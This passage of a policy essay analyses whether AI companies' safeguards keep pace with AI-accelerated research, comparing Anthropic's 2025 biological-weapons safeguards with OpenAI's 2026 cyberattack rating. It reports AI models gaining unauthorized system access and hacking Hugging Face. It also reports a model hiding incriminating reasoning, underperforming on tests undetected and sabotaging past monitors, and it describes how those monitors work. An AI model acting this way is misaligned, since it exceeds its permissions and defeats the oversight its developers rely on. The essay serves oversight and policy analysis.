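At ten times the ordinary pace, almost six years of ordinary progress could occur before the public read about the model that started it.

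The table is based on a constant pace, so it understates how much progress happens during a delay when research is still speeding up. Suppose a seven-month delay begins just as the pace reaches twice the old one. About 17 months of ordinary progress would occur during the delay on the steady path described earlier, and about 21 on the compounding path, compared with 14 in the table.

As research speeds up, a company could report more often so that the same amount of progress happens between reports. At five times the ordinary pace, a company that now reports every six months would have to report about every five weeks. Reviewers have so far needed more than twice that long, so they would have to work inside the company continuously instead of starting afresh with each report.

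### Security against states

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends security at about RAND's level 4. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites RAND's work on protecting model weights and concludes that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort and require measures far beyond those leading AI companies had in place.

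The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, who broadly agreed on four minimum measures. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, the company should understand in detail how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. The other two measures should be in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and only a handful of people helping. By then, the company should promptly tell its government about new dangers, and its security should be able to stop well-resourced attackers and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

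Clymer and colleagues want these measures finished by the time the threshold is reached, but many of the companies' obligations begin only then. In April 2025, the researchers estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A company that started that month would still be preparing most of them in April 2027.

Anthropic's schedule is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026. One of the roadmap's projects is to explore isolated networks, which have no internet connection. In May the company wrote that it doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. It also moved the deadline for the project's first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more general security improvements.

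By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was using it to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the physical security that a real version would need. For the general improvements, the goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list by July 1, 2027.

Anthropic also writes in the roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The security improvements are due several months later. If METR is right that progress had already roughly doubled by October 2026, the gap is closer to nine months.

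### Keeping track of what AI does inside the company

Anthropic plans to have its AI-searched records of AI development in place by January 1, 2027. Three incidents from 2026 illustrate the need for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

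Anthropic therefore had records of what its models did but apparently had not searched them for this kind of behavior. A company that takes three months to notice a break-in might also be slow to notice an AI system tampering with the training of its successor. If AI progress were twice as fast as usual, three months would bring six months' worth of progress.

By Clymer and colleagues' standard, this safeguard may already be late. They say AI has automated most of a company's research when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Laying off half the staff would cut output roughly in half, so a researcher uplift of about two would meet the standard. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was 2.5 in July 2026, almost six months before the deadline for the records.

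### Safety arguments when AI helps produce the evidence

It's harder to estimate how long a company would need to make a convincing safety argument when its own models may have manipulated the evidence. Clymer and colleagues say a company should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless it has a compelling reason to trust that AI.

Such a reason may be getting harder to find. Many companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes commit sabotage that the company's monitors missed. In ordinary tests, however, Astra respected security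 restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. The company therefore has more evidence that the model behaves well, but less reason to expect that it would notice if the model did not.

Anthropic has no date for this safeguard. In October it retired the existing form of its main alignment goal, and it is considering what should replace it. It had tested its safety arguments on models with deliberately introduced flaws, but less extensively than it had intended.

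The next table shows AI's contribution to the pace of progress, on the steady and compounding paths, on the date each safeguard is due under these schedules.

| Safeguard | Date | Speedup from AI, steady path | Speedup from AI, compounding path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central records, searched by AI | January 1, 2027 | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Most of the listed security improvements | July 1, 2027 | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
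| Isolated networks, if they take two years from May 2026 | May 2028 | 4.8 times | Path has ended |
| Safety argument for models that help produce the evidence | None | – | – |

If Anthropic meets its deadlines, then even on the compounding path the records will be in place at about the time the pace doubles, and most of the security improvements will be in place before it reaches fivefold. But the listed improvements may not be enough to reach level 4, and isolated networks could come too late on either path.

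### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, 2025

Triggers in two other fields have already taken effect, which gives some idea of how quickly a company can respond. The earlier one concerned models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy required such models to have a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include filtering out dangerous answers and better protecting the model's weights.

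Anthropic included this level in its first policy, in September 2023. In February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that its next model might well need the safeguards. It activated them on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established this.

There was therefore no gap between the declaration and the safeguards, and Anthropic did not have to pause anything. It had prepared for 20 months and had about three months' specific warning. In its roadmap, the company cites ASL-3 as an example of a public commitment that got several departments to work together on a deadline.

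Anthropic was ready partly because it had narrowed the requirement. On May 14, eight days before the activation, it changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main danger is that many people get around the filters, and the few employees able to steal a model add little to it. The company also argued that its threshold for automating entry-level research generally did not depend on theft. However, its current recommendations for the new automated research threshold include protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, a difficult part of the work that Anthropic left out in 2025.

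The safeguards also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August 2026 Risk Report, the filters were off for contractors' use of the models for eleven months. A company can declare its safeguards in place and still take most of a year to find and report a gap of this size, and a careful thief or a misaligned model would look for such gaps.

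### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks, 2026

OpenAI had much less warning. On July 21, 2026, it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several experts who thought the episode already met the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, where it had promised to halt development.

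The level's wording made it unclear whether the models had reached it. A model can reach the level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that the models had reached it on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they had exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the level met.

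OpenAI moved quickly on Astra, which had no part in the break-in. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a few days of internal tests, after which the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so it had not given the models behind the break-in that rating. OpenAI therefore acted within a day of its own determination, but its critics consider the response weeks late.

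OpenAI began pausing work before the declaration. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September, after the largest one had restarted.

| | Anthropic, biological weapons | OpenAI, cyberattacks |
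|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | February 2025: company warns that its next model may qualify | July 2026: break-in at Hugging Face; early August: tests of Astra |
| Declaration | May 22, 2025: cannot rule it out | August 7, 2026: cannot rule it out; confirmed September 1 |
| Safeguards judged sufficient | May 22, 2025 | August 28 for the largest training run; September 1 for release |
| Paused | Nothing | Some training for two weeks, the largest run for longer, and Astra work that did not meet the new security standard |
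| Main criticism | Security standard narrowed eight days earlier | Level already met in July; monitoring of internal use incomplete |

By August 18, OpenAI had substantially expanded its safeguards, requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It had previously concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest, leaving some training and other activity in which models used tools unmonitored. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, the company expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

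OpenAI had already begun to prepare. Its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the lower, High level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards against misaligned behavior in internal use. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI had five months to install a safeguard that was still incomplete when it was needed.

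Both cases suggest that a company can respond quickly, but a response to automated research would probably take longer. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability in days, but establishing that research has doubled in speed can take months. OpenAI's new safeguards were largely software and changes to its existing computing environment, while security against states also requires secure buildings, special hardware and vetted staff. A successful break-in is also hard to overlook, and a faster feedback loop may produce no event as noticeable.

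### Building in advance

The ASL-3 case supports the reply that a company can avoid most of the delay by building its safeguards early. This seems right for security, because a company can start securing its data centers without knowing exactly when its research will accelerate, and the work would be useful even if the acceleration never came. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a company tighten controls step by step as automation increases, so that no large task remains when it reaches a threshold.

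Early work on safeguards still competes for people with the company's other work, as the postponement of Anthropic's isolated-network project shows. A company may also not know what to build. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which safeguards will be needed, and the safety argument depends on how future models behave. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun.

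### Using AI to speed up safety work

AI can shorten the time it takes to build some safeguards. Anthropic runs public bug bounties that pay outsiders to find ways around its filters, and it planned to develop better testing internally. It met this goal more than two months early with an automated system. On eight questions about biological weapons, each tried against three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one to two days, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

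Safety work would keep pace with even a tenfold acceleration if all of it sped up this much, but, as with automated research, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a security program would ordinarily take 12 months, half of it software and testing and half of it construction, hardware and staff vetting. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the program takes 6.6 months. If AI progress is five times as fast as usual, 33 months' worth would occur in that time. That is much less than the 60 months' worth that would occur if the program still took a year, but far more than the 12 that would occur at the ordinary pace.

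The testing system was also easy to trust, because people can check whether an attack on a filter works. A safety argument is harder to check, and the AI that helps write it may be the same AI it is about. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This will save time only if the company can establish that the defending models are trustworthy.

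### Slowing down

Slowing research down is the only response that works for every safeguard, because it reduces how much progress happens in each month of delay. The research doesn't have to stop. If the remaining safeguards need D months, and the company thinks P months of ordinary progress would be safe before they are ready, its research can run at up to P/D times the ordinary pace. A company that needs eight more months and can accept 12 months of progress could run at up to 1.5 times the ordinary pace. At five times the ordinary pace, it would make those 12 months of progress in less than two and a half months.

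The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of P, and nobody knows how to estimate P precisely. A company would also have to measure its pace well enough to stay under the limit. It could avoid some of this difficulty by restricting what it controls directly, such as the computing power available to its AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has decided not to.

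OpenAI showed in August that a leading company will pause part of its work, despite what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted its largest run about five weeks after disclosing the break-in. Building security against states could require a company to hold back for a year or more while competitors continue, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation. OpenAI's policy requires a halt at its Critical level for self-improvement, but by then research may be moving at five times its old pace. The company would do better to slow down earlier, when each month spent building safeguards would delay research less.

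### What outsiders would see, and when

State laws give outsiders some information, but mostly about incidents and written policies. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A research speedup is not in itself an incident, so neither deadline would necessarily apply. California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are not public. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify which measurements companies must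 report.

The California law may also give a published trigger some legal force. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports an allegation that OpenAI broke the law in February by releasing a model without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI denies this. A state could act on such a complaint only if the company's commitments were worded clearly enough to show a breach.

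The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, would bring auditors into the companies sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Auditors could then check whether a company's safeguards exist and work, but hiring them would not by itself give the public any figures on how fast research is moving.

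Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, but not until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). By the start of that year, AI progress would be almost four times as fast on the steady path, and the compounding path would be within weeks of its end.
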